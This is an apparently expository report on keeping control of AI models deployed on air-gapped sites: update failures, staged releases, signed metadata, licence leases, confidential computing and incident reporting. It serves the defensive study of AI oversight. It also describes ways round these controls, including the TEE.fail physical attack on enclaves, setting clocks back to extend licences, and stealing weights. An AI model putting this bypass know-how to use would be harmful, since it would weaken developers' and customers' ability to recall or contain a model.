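The US military wants new models much sooner than a quarterly schedule would allow. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth told the Department's AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that it can deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release". He made this a main criterion for buying models. This is a target for the Department and its suppliers, not an order for every unit to install every new model by day 30. But he wanted rapid updates "across all echelons", and the strategy calls for giving staff AI models at all classification levels, so the target appears to cover isolated networks.

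To guarantee 30 days on a fixed schedule, the time between deliveries plus the time for testing and transfer can't exceed 30 days. If testing and transfer take 16 days, for example, deliveries have to leave at least every 14 days. The Department could instead send each model as soon as it comes out, which would leave up to 30 days for testing and transfer. Either way, the evaluators would have to work faster than in the example of three people checking answers for a month, or there would have to be more of them.

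Hegseth preferred speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also wanted to remove obstacles in testing, certification and the formal approval that a military system needs before it can operate. The Department's tests are its main protection against a faulty or poisoned new version of a model it can't inspect. If it meets the target by testing less, it will get fixes sooner but be more likely to install a faulty or poisoned version.

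The 180 days allowed for removing Claude suggest that replacing a model people already depend on may take longer than 30 days. The 30-day target is also hard to apply to Claude Gov and similar models, which have no public release to count from. Hegseth gave no time frame for repairing a model already in service, so fixing a known hole in a filter could take longer than deploying a new model.

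## How do updates to remote devices fail?

A site that rushes to install an update may fix one flaw and break something else. Makers of locks, cars, pacemakers and security software have all sent customers updates that did damage, and those failures have left far more public evidence than failed updates to AI models. In the table, "firmware" means the built-in software that runs a device.

| Update | Devices | Fault | How people noticed | Recovery |
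|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockState smart locks, August 2017 | About 500 | Firmware for a different model | Locks stopped working and went offline | Owners sent back the electronics or waited for a new lock |
| Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators, from August 2017 | 17 needed replacing | Update left the device stuck in backup mode | Doctors could no longer program it | A new implant |
| CrowdStrike security software, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | A file made the software look for a value that didn't exist | Windows crashed | Staff removed the file, often by hand |
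| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025 | Up to 24,238 | Two control units stopped communicating properly | Cars lost power on the road | A temporary fix from the maker's servers |

### Tests that missed the fault

LockState sold internet-connected locks that let landlords give guests entry codes remotely. In August 2017 the company sent its 6000i locks firmware meant for its 7000i model, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Smart Locks Lobotomized After Failed Automatic Update* (2017). The locks stopped working properly and could no longer receive updates. LockState told Threatpost that about 200 of the affected customers were Airbnb hosts.

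LockState told owners by email that their locks had lost contact with its web service, "making a remote fix impossible", according to IBTimes UK's *Airbnb guests locked out as 'fatal' software update cripples hundreds*. The update had in effect put an air gap between LockState and the locks. Owners could still use a physical key, but to get a lock repaired they had to post at least its back half to LockState, according to Bitdefender. Gizmodo Australia reports that owners who wanted a replacement before sending back their lock faced a wait of 14 to 18 days. The locks would have rejected the update if each had compared its own model number with one in the file.

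CrowdStrike's failure had a subtler cause. Its Falcon program watches a computer for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack methods. These files are configuration data, not code, and they change what Falcon detects without changing the program itself. They resemble the urgent filter updates that an AI developer might send to an isolated site.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a new type of detection rule. The definition had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. During testing, the 21st field always held a wildcard, which matches any value, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. Several files of this type then worked on customers' machines.

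On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file with a real condition in the 21st field. An automated checker approved the file because the checker was also written for 21 values from Falcon. Falcon supplied fewer, so it tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) reports that over 8.5 million machines were affected.

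Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again before they could download a corrected file, and someone had to delete the bad file from each one in person. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back in contact with CrowdStrike.

The file and the program had passed separate checks, but nobody had run them together. An isolated site should therefore switch on a new filter's real rules when it tests the filter on its spare system.

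### Parts that no longer fit together

*Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, on the car sales site Cars.com, reports that Jeep released an update to the cars' entertainment and communications system on 10 October 2025, and that owners soon described sudden losses of power while driving. The update could disrupt communication between the car's wireless unit and the processor that controls its hybrid engine, causing the processor to restart, sometimes while the car was moving.

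According to the manufacturer's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710*, 2025), reports from customers and dealers began reaching the company on the day of the release. The manufacturer opened an investigation on 14 October, the same day NHTSA called to say it had received more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer knew of no accidents or injuries. It used its update records to identify the cars at risk and changed a setting on its own servers to stop the power loss while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

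A change on the supplier's servers has no effect on an AI model behind an air gap. The supplier can list the sites with a faulty version only if they have reported what they installed.

Customers can accept one half of a fix and not the other, as happened with Abbott's pacemakers and defibrillators. In 2016 an investment firm claimed that attackers could reach the implants through a bedside monitor that sends data to the patient's doctor. Abbott patched the monitors first, over the internet. Saxon writes in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that the patch reached about 300,000 monitors within two months, covering more than 80% of actively monitored patients. The implants also needed new firmware, but a doctor had to install it at a clinic, and many patients whose monitors were patched did not get it.

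*Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (Qian, Channels and colleagues, 2022) describes a 56-year-old woman whose remote monitor received a software patch while her defibrillator kept its old firmware. The monitor connected to the defibrillator and disconnected several times in a short period. The old firmware treated this as a possible attack and switched the defibrillator to a basic backup mode. In this mode the device reacted to any heart rate above 146 beats a minute, instead of the 160 her doctors had chosen, and gave her painful shocks that she probably didn't need. The backup mode also saved no heart recordings, so the doctors couldn't confirm what had happened.

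About 0.30% of some 83,000 defibrillators under remote monitoring reset themselves in this way, and none of the ones that reset had the new firmware. An isolated AI system could get into a similar state if the customer accepts new filters every month but puts off new weights for a year. The developer may never have tested this month's filter with last year's model. If the site has a simpler backup model for emergencies, that model needs logging too, because people will want to know what happened while it was in use.

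### Why most patients didn't get the new firmware

Flaws in some Abbott pacemakers could have let a skilled attacker near the patient send commands to the device or drain its battery, according to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2017) counted 465,000 affected devices in the United States and said the update took about three minutes.

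Doctors had to weigh the risk of an attack that nobody had yet carried out against the small but known risk of the pacemaker update. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* lists how often the maker's earlier updates had gone wrong. In 0.161% of cases the device reloaded its old firmware, in 0.023% it lost its settings, and in 0.003% it stopped working entirely. For patients who couldn't live without constant pacing, CISA relayed advice to do the update where staff could quickly provide a temporary pacemaker or a replacement.

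The new firmware was about as safe as expected from those figures. Abbott reported complications in 0.032% of updates by November 2019. Qian and colleagues cite a 2020 study led by Saxon in which the update left 9 of 220,500 pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 defibrillators permanently in backup mode, so they had to be replaced. That is about one device in 24,500. If those totals include devices that never got the update, the true rate could be nearer one in 6,000.

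Even so, only 24% of active devices had the new firmware. Doctors were less likely to update pacemakers in patients who depended on them, and Saxon called delay justifiable because nobody had reported an attack. Qian and colleagues recommend updating every eligible device. The figures for defibrillators support this advice, since the 0.30% rate of resets with old firmware is roughly nine times the rate of complications from the update, although not every reset leads to a shock. Both sides have ties to Abbott, the maker. Saxon chairs its medical advisory board on cybersecurity, and one of Qian's co-authors works for the company.

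The operator of an isolated AI model faces a similar choice. As with the pacemakers, the customers who rely on the model most have the strongest reason to delay updates, so the most important systems may also be the most out of date.

### Urgent patching on a classified network

On 17 November 2026, an internal network the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses to communicate classified information went down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives two explanations. The NSA said the outage happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that staff had been patching flaws in the programming language PHP after an alert in October, and that some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

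Both explanations may be true, because the maintenance may have been the patching. Clayton's remark is too brief to show whether better testing would have prevented the outage. But the NSA outage is the closest of these cases to an air-gapped AI system, since agencies normally keep classified networks apart from the internet. If outsiders couldn't reach the NSA's network, its staff had more time to test the patch than the staff of a public website would have had.

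### Releasing an update in stages

CrowdStrike has since started sending each new detection file to a small "canary" group of machines first. It collects telemetry from them for a while, then sends the file to a larger group and repeats the process, or withdraws the file if something goes wrong. Customers also have more control over where and when they install these files. Experts proposed something similar for the pacemakers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 lessons for the FDA following Abbott’s cybersecurity recall*: a public pilot to measure how often the update did harm.

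A small first group is enough to reveal a fault that affects every device, but it often misses rare faults. If an update ruins one device in 24,500, a trial on 1,000 devices has about a 4% chance of including at least one failure. The maker would need a trial of about 73,500 devices to have a 95% chance, and no AI developer has close to that many isolated sites.

Staging also misses faults that take a long time to appear. Microsoft partly blamed its worldwide outage of 11 November 2026 on a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. A two-week trial would have found the defect only if the conditions that triggered it had occurred during those two weeks.

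An air gap also delays staged releases, because the developer needs results from the first group before it can supply the next. Suppose every site gets deliveries once a quarter, and a few isolated sites try each release first. The trial sites need a month to install the release and perhaps two weeks to watch it, so the other sites must wait for the next delivery, 90 days later. This increases their average exposure window from 75 days to 165.

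A developer can avoid most of this delay by using its hosted customers as the first group and giving them new weights several weeks before copying those weights to a disk. This won't reveal faults that depend on an isolated site's own hardware or documents, and it doesn't help with a model such as Claude Gov that has no public version. In those cases, the developer needs at least one isolated customer willing to go first and send back a short report.

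### Keeping a way back

Many phones and other devices store two copies of their software so they can recover from a failed update. The device runs from copy A while it writes the update over copy B. It then restarts from B and checks that everything works. If the check succeeds, B becomes the normal copy. If B crashes or fails the check several times, a small program that never changes restarts the device from A, so nobody has to visit the device to fix it.

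Whether a fallback works depends on what the device checks. LockState's locks would probably have recovered if they had stored a second copy of their software and tested whether they could still reach the company's web service. Checking only that the software had started might not have been enough. A reliable fallback could also have helped Philips in June 2026, when some of its Hue Bridge Pro hubs, which control smart lights, stopped responding after an update. Ars Technica's *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements* (2026) notes that Philips had described the update as "several small changes".

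Keeping an AI model's old weights takes only disk space, but staff also need to keep the filter, system instructions and supporting software that worked with them. Otherwise, rolling back an update may leave the device running a combination that nobody has tested.

### Signed metadata and the problem of old versions

A digital signature can show that an update came from the developer, but not that it is the newest update or that it suits a particular machine. The Update Framework, a public specification for secure software updates, deals with part of this by adding several small signed files, called metadata:

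- The *root* file lists which keys the system should trust and how many of them must sign each kind of file. The developer can require several signatures, so that a thief with one key can't approve an update.
- The *targets* file gives the size and hash of every file in the release.
- The *snapshot* file records which versions of the lists belong together, so that nobody can combine parts of different releases.
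- The *timestamp* file identifies the latest snapshot and soon expires. An attacker who keeps supplying last year's release will be caught out when its timestamp expires.

An air gap makes an expiring timestamp harder to use. In an online system the timestamp may expire after only a day, but a disk that takes 30 days to get through scanning, testing and approval would arrive with that timestamp already expired. The developer has to set an expiry longer than the whole process, which gives an attacker longer to pass off an old release as new. The site also needs a reliable clock, because it can't check the time over the internet.

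These files might not have prevented LockState's failure, because the company could have validly signed the wrong firmware. Uptane, a version of the framework for cars, adds signed instructions about which file belongs on which control unit. AI developers could sign similar instructions for each combination of model, filter and hardware.

The framework also makes a system refuse any release with a lower version number than the one it already has. This keeps out older versions with known vulnerabilities, but it also prevents the site from undoing a bad update. Suppose version 8 of a model fixes a dangerous jailbreak but starts refusing ordinary maintenance questions. The site would want to return to version 7, but that would let anyone who knows the jailbreak use it again.

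One way to reduce the conflict is to keep accepting version 7 during a trial period and block it only after version 8 has passed its tests, though attackers can still exploit the old hole until then. The developer can also give each release a security number separate from its version number, and raise it only after fixing a serious flaw. Staff can then move freely between releases with the same security number, but can't return to one with a known hole.

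If version 8 fixed a serious flaw, the developer can combine the weights from version 7 with a new filter that blocks the jailbreak, and release the result as version 9. The site gets its useful model back without lowering the version number, but it has to wait for another delivery. A careful developer would therefore put that combination on the original disk as a spare.

### Faults that leave a model running

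The lessons from devices apply well to AI updates that fail visibly, for example when a file doesn't suit the site's hardware or a new filter crashes the program that runs the model. Recovery should be easier than it was for LockState or CrowdStrike, except at unstaffed plants, because most sites have a few servers in one building with administrators nearby.

The comparison doesn't hold when an updated model still works but has become worse. A driver notices at once when a car loses power, but honest employees won't notice if a model starts refusing fewer dangerous requests, because they don't make such requests. Weaker reasoning may show up only as a few more mistakes in long reports, and each reader may blame them on a badly written question. The automatic fallback won't help, because the model starts normally and answers every prompt.

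Staff have to measure a fault like this to find it. Suppose the old model refused 98% of harmful test requests and the new one refuses 95%, so that two and a half times as many get through. Staff would need to give each model about 600 such requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty would be far too few, since the new model would be expected to fail on just one. Some of the requests should be the site's own, since the developer may have trained the new model on the published ones.

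Restoring the old model after a bad update doesn't undo the damage. A car drives normally once it has working software again, but if a model wrote subtly faulty code for two months, that code stays in the customer's programs. Staff can find it only if they recorded which version of the model, filter and instructions produced each answer. Adding those three version numbers to every log entry takes almost no storage, but a site has to start doing so before the bad update arrives.

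## Can a developer recall or disable a model it cannot reach?

A site that has kept its old model can go back to it without the developer's help. Recall is harder when only the developer wants the model gone, perhaps because of a dangerous ability that the customer hasn't noticed or finds useful. The developer then has to persuade the customer to switch the model off, or rely on a limit built in before delivery.

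### What an air gap removes from earlier plans

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for dealing with AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It borrows from cybersecurity incident response and lists five kinds of correction, all of which an air gap weakens.

| Correction | What the developer of a hosted model can do | What is left behind an air gap |
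|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a person or group, or admit only approved ones | The customer can block its own users, whom the developer can't identify |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts an hour | A cap set before delivery, which the developer can't lower |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter replies, or stop users from fine-tuning the model | Whatever filters and settings came with the model |
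| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes uses and penalise anyone who breaks the ban | A ban in the contract, which the developer can't police |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power or delete it | The customer has to act, or a built-in limit has to take effect |

In one of their scenarios, journalists discover that people are using a model to destabilise a small country. The developer restores an hourly cap on prompts, exempts approved customers in fields such as energy and emergency services, and tells everyone else by email. Managers at an air-gapped site could learn of the misuse from the news, but the cap wouldn't apply to their machine until somebody carried in the update.

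O'Brien and colleagues limited their plan to models whose access the developer or another supplier controls, and called the restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models. They advised developers to keep that control and to be careful with partners who hold the weights. They gave this advice two years before Google began selling Gemini behind an air gap. They also advised developers to agree on corrections with customers in advance by contract, which developers can still do without a connection to the model.

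### A contract to delete or return the model

The customer can promise to delete the model or return the machine when the developer gives notice, which can be done by telephone or letter. The contract should specify who may order a recall, on what grounds, how many days the customer has to comply, and which copies the recall covers.

A forgotten backup could undo a recall, and a careful site may have more copies of the model than the developer expects. Besides the running model, it may keep the disk the model arrived on, the previous version in case of a bad update, routine backups, and any version the customer has trained on its own data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on protecting models while they run, warns that insecure backups may defeat the secrecy of the weights.

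The developer can ask two administrators to sign a statement that they have deleted everything, so that a false statement would be a breach of contract. Remote attestation gives stronger evidence if the hardware supports it. The developer sends a random number with the recall notice, the machine includes it in a signed report of the software it is now running, and staff bring the report out. The random number proves that the report was made after the developer issued the notice. But the report covers only that machine, and the customer could still have a copy on another.

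Car recalls give some idea of how many owners act when nobody forces them to. NHTSA found that 60% of the vehicles recalled by major makers of cars and light trucks in the United States between 2014 and 2018 had received the repair by the fifth quarter of the recall. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, gives a higher average of 75%, with 83% for newer vehicles and 44% for those between five and ten years old. The trade publication Digital Dealer reports that about 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025 had received repairs by February 2026, which it calls exceptionally high. Owners whose cars were recalled late in the year had only had a few months to get them repaired.

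A connection makes a recall much easier. In December 2024 Tesla recalled nearly 700,000 vehicles over a tyre-pressure warning, and Dealership Guy News (2024) reported that month that an over-the-air software update had already completed the repair.

Unlike a carmaker, a developer with fifty isolated customers can telephone every one of them about a recall. But a customer who gives up a model may have nothing to replace it with, whereas a car owner loses only an afternoon to a free repair. The developer will probably get more cooperation if it sends a replacement with the recall notice. Old installations are likely to be the most difficult, because the administrators who signed the contract may have left.

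### A licence that runs out

Under a licence lease, the model stops unless the developer keeps renewing its permission to run, so the developer can recall it by not renewing. Unless someone has bypassed the licence check, the model can't run past the lease's expiry date, and the developer doesn't need the customer to confirm that it has stopped.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how to do this offline for a different purpose, which was to let a regulator disable AI chips that somebody had smuggled or was using to train dangerous models. Each licence is a small signed file that allows one chip a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, enough to keep a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second going for just under a week. Renewal for an isolated AI model could follow much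 the same steps:

1. The machine produces a request containing its identity number, the version of the model, the number of the last licence it used, and a random number.
2. Staff check the request and carry it to a connected computer, from which they can email it to the developer.
3. The developer checks that the customer is entitled to the model and that it hasn't withdrawn that version. It then signs a new licence.
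4. Staff carry the licence into the site.
5. The machine verifies the signature, checks that the licence is for that machine, and checks that its number is higher than any it has used before. This stops the customer from using one licence twice or on several machines.
6. The machine records the licence as used and extends the model's running time. When the time runs out, the model stops.

The customer might save up licences to keep running the model after the developer stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the developer ask for an attested report that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. If a licence expires on a certain date, an administrator may be able to extend it by setting the machine's clock back. Licences that count cycles avoid this problem, but in Petrie's design a chip loses the rest of its licence when it powers down, so a site with an unreliable power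 supply would need spare licences.

Microsoft already leases some AI software to air-gapped customers, mainly for transcribing speech, translating and reading documents. According to Microsoft, the licence file also serves as the decryption key for some of the software's files, so a customer can't get around the lease just by removing the licence check. Usage records stay on site, and customers pay for a year at a time. This looks more like a way to charge for offline use than a safety measure, but it shows that a lease can work without a connection.

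A disconnected licence can also easily run out. Ghosh (2024), in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, asked for help on Microsoft's support forum two days before an air-gapped customer's trial licence expired. A Microsoft employee replied that trials last three months, after which the customer could buy an annual licence or connect to the internet for billing. A site that has to stay disconnected can't use the second option. The networking company F5 gives most of its disconnected licences no grace period, according to its *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments*. F5 also tells customers to submit a usage report before the licence expires, so it receives some telemetry at renewal.

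### How long should a lease be?

A short lease removes a dangerous model sooner but gives the customer more chances to miss a renewal. If the lease lasts T days and the developer withdraws the model at a random moment, the model keeps running for T/2 days on average. The site needs 365/T renewals a year, and if a fraction f of them fail, it can expect 365f/T lapses a year. The table's figures are illustrative and assume that 1% of renewals fail.

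| Length of lease | Average time a withdrawn model keeps running | Renewals a year | Lapses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 52 | 0.52 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 12 | 0.12 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 4 | 0.04 |
| 365 days | About 183 days | 1 | 0.01 |

A site on a weekly lease would lose its model about once every two years, and one on a 90-day lease about once every 25 years. A developer with 100 such customers would have 52 unplanned shutdowns a year on weekly leases and four on 90-day leases. Halving the lease halves the average delay but doubles the number of lapses, so improving both requires more reliable renewals.

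Renewing licences early can prevent accidental shutdowns. If each licence lasts 120 days but the site renews every 90, staff have 30 days to try again, so lost files and missed couriers would rarely stop the model. However, a withdrawn model would keep running for 75 days on average, instead of 45 with a 90-day licence renewed at expiry. Early renewal also does little about a strike or legal dispute that lasts longer than the 30 days.

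Weekly leases could also use up the memory a chip has for recording licences. Petrie proposes recording each used licence in memory that nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits would last about 25 years with 90-day leases and less than two years with weekly ones.

### Weights that open only on approved hardware

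A lease is easy to defeat if the customer can copy the weights to another machine and run them there with different software. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The developer encrypts the weights and supplies the key only to hardware that can prove what it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give delivery to customers' own premises as one use for such a system, and describe the release of the key roughly as follows:

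1. The customer stores the encrypted weights on an ordinary disk, where they are useless without the key.
2. The machine starts a program in a protected area of the processor, and the hardware computes a hash of that program.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one secret.
4. The hardware signs an attestation containing the hash and the public key, and the machine sends it to a key server.
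5. The server checks the hardware's signature and compares the hash with the one the developer approved.
6. If both are right, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program in the protected area can open it.
7. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model without letting them out.

Graphics processors do most of a model's calculations, so the protection has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the main processor and the graphics processor each produce an attestation, and the graphics processor releases its session keys only after both pass. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown below 7% for a small Llama model and near zero for a larger one.

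An air gap makes the fourth step difficult because the key server is normally in a cloud or on the developer's own machine. Staff could carry the attestation out and the encrypted key back in. But the temporary secret key needed to decrypt the reply exists only in the machine's protected memory, so if the machine restarts before the reply arrives, staff have to start again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider putting the key server inside the protected area itself. This would let an isolated site start the model without outside contact, but the developer could no longer refuse to release the key.

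In either case, withholding the key does not affect a model that is already running, because the key is in memory. To recall the model, a developer therefore also needs a lease, under which the protected program checks the licence and erases the weights when the licence expires.

Google combines the two in the connected version of on-site Gemini. According to Google Cloud, the machine has to keep confirming its attestation with Google over the internet, and if the signal stops for more than 30 minutes in a row, the model shuts down until the signal returns. This is in effect a 30-minute lease. It gives Google very tight control, but it doesn't suit customers that bought a local model to keep working through internet outages longer than half an hour.

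### Opening or unplugging an air-gapped Gemini machine

The air-gapped version of Gemini can't depend on a constant signal. The fullest public description of how it protects the model comes from Dave Driggers, chief executive of Cirrascale, which supplies Gemini on a Dell server with eight NVIDIA graphics processors. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), he says the model exists only in volatile memory, so it is lost as soon as the power is off.

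Driggers describes a stronger response to tampering, in which the machine switches itself off if anyone violates its confidential computing protections. Switching off erases the model, and the machine records that this has happened. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly connects the machine to Google over a private line. If the customer can never allow that, Cirrascale unplugs and purges the server and replaces it with one that has the new version installed.

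Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) gives the same account of an intrusion, but it too relies on Cirrascale, which sells the machines. Cirrascale's own announcement, *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026), confirms that customers can run Gemini fully air-gapped but doesn't mention tampering. What counts as tampering is therefore uncertain. A sensor might detect someone opening the case, or the machine might react only when its attestation fails.

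Driggers also doesn't explain how a fully isolated site gets its model back after a power cut. If the site needs a private line or another server, as it does for a new version, Google could refuse to restore the model after any power cut, and the customer may wait days for a delivery. If the machine can restore the model by itself, an encrypted copy and a way to obtain the key must remain on site. A buyer should find out which applies before relying on the model for anything urgent.

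These protections are designed to prevent theft and are less useful for recall. Driggers mentions no expiry date, so a withdrawn model would keep running for as long as the customer left the power on. The server swap is more useful because Cirrascale takes the old model away, so the developer doesn't have to trust the customer to delete it.

### Attacks on protected processors

In 2025 researchers published several practical attacks that defeat confidential computing when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes one called TEE.fail, which works against recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs control of the operating system and places a small, cheap device between a memory chip and the motherboard. The attack takes about three minutes. The researchers told SecurityWeek that it also breaks the attestation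 of NVIDIA's graphics processors, which rely on the main processor's protection. A key server that accepts a false attestation may release the weights to a machine the attacker controls.

The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who watches the memory can learn from the repetitions. Fixing this requires changing the processor's hardware, so a developer can't do it by sending updates on a disk, and the machines it has already delivered will stay vulnerable.

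Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says its protection is not meant to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD takes the same position. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these protected areas are supposed to deal with. The disagreement matters much more on a customer's premises than in a cloud. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's design protects against the company that runs the cloud software but assumes that whoever physically holds the machine will not attack the hardware. That assumption is reasonable in a guarded data centre, but at an isolated site the machine is held by the customer, whom the developer wants to keep away from the weights.

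The graphics processor has a further gap. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's protection controls which programs may read the processor's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that the makers of these systems have generally accepted less resistance to physical attack in return for speed.

How much this matters depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. Petrie accepted the risk that physical attacks could defeat his chip licences, because a smuggler would have to repeat them reliably on thousands of chips. Someone stealing weights has to succeed only once, and can then run the copy anywhere without a lease. A bank has little reason to try this and a lot to lose if the developer finds out, but an intelligence service that bought a machine through a front company might well try.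 Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report in which the research organisation RAND requires protection against physical attacks for models so dangerous that states must be kept from stealing them. On the evidence of 2025, a developer shouldn't rely on current processors for that protection.

### When a credential expires by accident

A lock may also stop a system that nobody meant to disable. On 9 March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecasts and its Chromecast Audio, small devices that play video or music from a phone, stopped working in homes around the world. Thomson (2025) traces the failure to the expiry of a ten-year certificate that Google had created to authenticate the devices. Users saw an "untrusted device" message, although the devices themselves had not changed.

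Google (2025) told users on its support forum not to reset their devices, but many had already done so because resetting is the usual remedy. Google began sending out a fix on 13 March, which devices had to be online to receive. Devices that users had reset couldn't be set up again without a new version of a phone app, which reached everybody on 20 March, 11 days after the failure. In the meantime, some users reported that they could add the device again by setting their phone's date to before 9 March, though one found that it still wouldn't play anything.

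If a certificate expires on an isolated AI system, the problem lasts until somebody brings the fix to the site. A lease increases this risk because the system then depends on the licence, the key that verifies it, and the certificates behind the hardware's attestation. Renewing the licence every 90 days doesn't help if it depends on a ten-year certificate that everyone has forgotten and that certificate expires. The developer should give the customer a list of every expiry date in the system at delivery, and the customer can test for forgotten ones by setting the clock forward on a spare machine.

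### The objection to a disabling mechanism

Customers have a strong reason to refuse a lease because somebody might use it against them. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly out of fear that the company could shut Claude off during an operation, and a lease would have given Anthropic that power. A developer could withhold renewals to win a price dispute, or its government could order it to withhold them from a foreign customer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends licences for AI chips because governments could use them as a "controllable pause button". A ministry that bought an isolated system to escape foreign control would be unlikely to want one that a foreign government could pause.

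The lease might also fail when the customer most needs the model. In a war or a flood, the courier may not get through, and the developer's office may be closed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries.

One reply is to divide the power to renew. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or a fraction of them, such as two out of three. If each of three signers is independently unavailable 1% of the time, about 3% of renewals fail when all three must sign, but only about 0.03% fail when any two are enough. A two-out-of-three rule also stops any single signer from blocking the customer, though it protects the customer much less if all the signers are in one country and answer to the same government.

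The lock can also restrict the model instead of shutting it down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run at reduced capacity after their licence expires. For a language model, the developer could let it keep answering ordinary questions but stop it from running programs or controlling other machines. This would suit a licence that lapsed because a courier was late, but it would be a poor response to a model that gives out dangerous instructions, since the model could still do that even with these limits.

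For emergencies such as a flood or a closed office, the developer could leave a sealed licence at the site that runs for 30 days and records its use. The customer could also use it to keep a withdrawn model running for another month, and both sides would have to accept that risk.

Defenders of leases can fairly argue that a site that can't operate for a few days without its model is already vulnerable, because power supplies and processors fail too. O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, such as a less capable system or human operators. However, servers usually fail one at a time, whereas a withheld renewal or a forgotten certificate can stop every site on the same day, including those meant to back each other up. Giving sites different renewal dates would spread out accidental lapses but not deliberate ones.

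For most commercial customers, a 90-day lease with a month's margin for renewal seems reasonable if the contract says when the developer may refuse to renew. A lease is much harder to defend for a system that people's lives depend on, because a good model would also stop working if the lease expired. Replacing the machines under supervision would remove a bad model without that risk. Developers also have limited power to insist on a lease, since a customer that finds it unacceptable can instead download an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

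## How do developers learn of incidents at isolated sites, and what must be reported?

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in the United States and Canada, three of whom died from the effects. The four hospitals involved at first treated the accidents as isolated events. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, was in the best position to connect them. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and government files to work out why the company did not connect them.

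| Accident | First explanation | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The patient's disease, or a normal reaction to treatment | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he asked about was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A faulty switch | Changed the switch; warned four US users without mentioning an injury |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Possibly a heating pad, then "cause unknown" | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the damage |
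| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | An electric shock | Said it knew of no other overdoses |
| Tyler, April 1986 | A software fault, once the hospital's physicist had reproduced it | Confirmed the fault and told users to disable a key |
| Yakima, January 1987 | A fault in the machine, which a week of checks traced to software | Gave users detailed instructions nine days later |

AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. After the Marietta overdose, the hospital's physicist telephoned to ask whether the machine could fail to spread its beam. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the accident at the time, although the physicist had asked "some rather odd questions". In February 1986, seven months after the Hamilton accident, AECL assured the Yakima hospital that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage".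 AECL's claim that the new switch had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer gave the Yakima staff another reason to trust it.

The accidents had at least two causes. One programming error caused the two at Tyler and another caused the second at Yakima, but nobody established what caused the first three. In each accident, a machine that relied on software for safety burned a patient. Somebody sorting the reports by suspected cause would have filed them under switches, heating pads and electric shocks, and might have missed the pattern. An AI developer should therefore sort incidents first by what the model did, and only later by cause.

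### How one hospital found the fault

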